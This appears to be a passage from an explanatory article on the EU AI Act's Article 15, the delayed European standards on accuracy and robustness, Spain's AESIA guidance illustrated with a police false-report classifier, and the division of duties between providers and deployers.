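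Article 15 doesn't list planted instructions, the main danger for AI agents, among the attacks it names, although they could count as inputs designed to make a model fail. The draft defines them under the name "indirect prompt injection". Its clause on threats to generative models is about a page long and follows some eleven pages on the problems that Article 15 names.

### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

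CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, shows this plan as of May 2025. In Serbia, comments on the joint document closed on January 6, 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In guides dated December 2025, AESIA still tells providers that the joint document will be the basis for assessing both properties.

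That advice is out of date. Two new projects began on August 4, 2026, for DIN's Part 4 on accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and Part 5 on robustness (prEN 18229-5). Neither has a draft listed. Part 2 seems to have become a standard on transparency. DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary underneath describes transparency, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, has also changed the title. DIN expects the Part 2 draft to come out in January 2027, and anyone who buys it for accuracy and robustness may find that it covers transparency instead.

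The new plan matches the Commission's request, which listed accuracy and robustness separately, but it leaves little time. The cybersecurity draft is scheduled to take about eight months from the start of its comment period to publication. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment by the end of March 2027 to be ready when the first high-risk duties start that December, not counting time for the Commission's review. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, had already reported that work on the Act's standards was slower than expected, partly because committee members struggled to agree on what new standards should cover.

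Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the delay in these standards leaves providers unsure which specifications they will have to meet. In the meantime, AESIA refers them to international standards on measuring classifier performance and on the robustness of neural networks.

### From metric to paperwork in Spain

AESIA's guides aren't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update them to take account of the Digital Omnibus. They do show, step by step, what compliance might involve for the provider of the police system:

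1. **Data.** The provider collects reports in Spanish from the whole country, in equal proportion from each region, and anonymises them all with the same software. It gives every report a code calculated from its text, which makes it easy to check that no report is in both the training and test sets.
2. **Accuracy metric.** The system sorts reports into true and false, and the main risk is that it mishandles a true one. The provider chooses AUC.
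3. **Robustness.** The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks how much the system's output changes.
4. **Faults.** It runs the system in several data centres so that police stations can always use it.
5. **Changes over time.** It assumes that the content of reports will change. Officers can record the truth when the system has made a mistake, and the provider uses these corrections in later training.
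6. **Documentation.** It reports the AUC, a confusion matrix and the results on different subsets of the data in a model card, a standard summary of how a model works and performs.

AUC is a poor measure of the stated risk. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 reports are false, and that the system flags 400 of those along with 475 genuine ones. More than half the people it flags are telling the truth, yet its AUC could be about 0.96, assuming that the scores for genuine and false reports follow bell curves of equal width. The guide's appendix recommends a precision-recall curve when one class is much rarer than the other. The confusion matrix would also reveal the problem, but only if the test data contain a realistic share of false reports. If the test data contained equal numbers of genuine and false reports, 94% of the flagged reports would be false, which would hide the problem.

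The model card also includes perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity is a very weak indicator of whether a report is true.

The robustness test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but its results are hard to interpret. It replaces ten words in a 200-word report. Changing "knife" to "umbrella" may make the story less believable, so a different score isn't necessarily an error. The test also leaves out more likely changes, such as regional slang. AESIA leaves the provider to decide how much the output may vary.

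Step 5 could create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses. An officer who trusts the system may not investigate a true report that it has labelled false, and so may never discover the error. Nobody would then correct the label, and the system could later be trained on it. The police could limit this by fully investigating a random sample of reports, whatever their scores.

On accuracy, Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the test methods and data, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. The documentation must also give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and include a plan to monitor performance after the sale. AESIA warns that the trustworthiness of a model card depends on the person who fills it in.

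### What providers and deployers each have to do

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements of Article 15. The deployer, here the police force, has fewer duties, mainly in Article 26.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reaches appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, tests them and documents the results | Assigns competent, trained people to oversee the system |
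| Instructions | Writes them and declares the accuracy | Follows them |
| Data | Chooses suitable training and test data | Makes sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
| During use | Monitors performance and corrects problems | Monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, suspends use if there is a risk, and keeps logs |

AESIA goes further and recommends that providers build in a screen that shows accuracy over time and an alert for when performance drops below the guaranteed level. It also recommends that deployers train their staff to understand both. A deployer can hardly notice a gradual decline without such tools, so in practice the quality of its monitoring depends on what the provider has built.

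Responsibility is harder to assign for settings that the deployer can change, such as the alert threshold each hospital chose for the sepsis model. AESIA advises providers to document the range of every adjustable setting. A deployer that stays within the range is following the instructions, and the provider should have tested the system across that range. If the deployer goes outside it, the declared accuracy no longer applies and the deployer may be in breach of its own duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

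### The dispute over open wording

No single minimum score would suit every system that Article 15 covers. AESIA's other example ranks employees for promotion and is measured by how near the top of the list it places the most suitable people, so a legal minimum for AUC would not be meaningful for it. A minimum could also go out of date quickly, since Epic's second sepsis model would easily have passed one based on the first model's performance.

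For the same reason, it is hard to write standards that apply to all kinds of AI. *Lost in Vagueness* argues for robustness standards that take account of context. It also reports the Joint Research Centre's view that the standards should set a few general requirements and add rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. The planned accuracy standard follows the Centre's approach, since StandICT.eu describes it as not specific to any sector.

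The main objection is that deciding how many genuine victims the police may wrongly doubt in order to catch a given number of liars isn't a technical matter. Voters can hold a parliament responsible for that decision, but not a committee of standards experts. The Commission's review only partly answers this objection, because it compares each standard with an Act that requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

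Judging by the drafts, though, the committee isn't making this decision either. It requires the provider to set the limit. This is arguably worse, because the provider has a commercial interest in a limit that its product can meet. Suppose the supplier decides that wrongly flagging 10% of genuine reports is acceptable, and follows every step of the standards. Once the Commission has cited the standards, the supplier would probably benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that considered 10% far too high would have to prove that without a figure in the law or the standards to rely on.

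Article 15's open wording is therefore easier to defend for the choice of metric than for the amount of harm a system may do. Governments could limit harm in particular uses, such as policing, without putting numbers into Article 15. A police force could also write its own limit into the purchase contract and check the system against the force's past reports before any officer sees a score.
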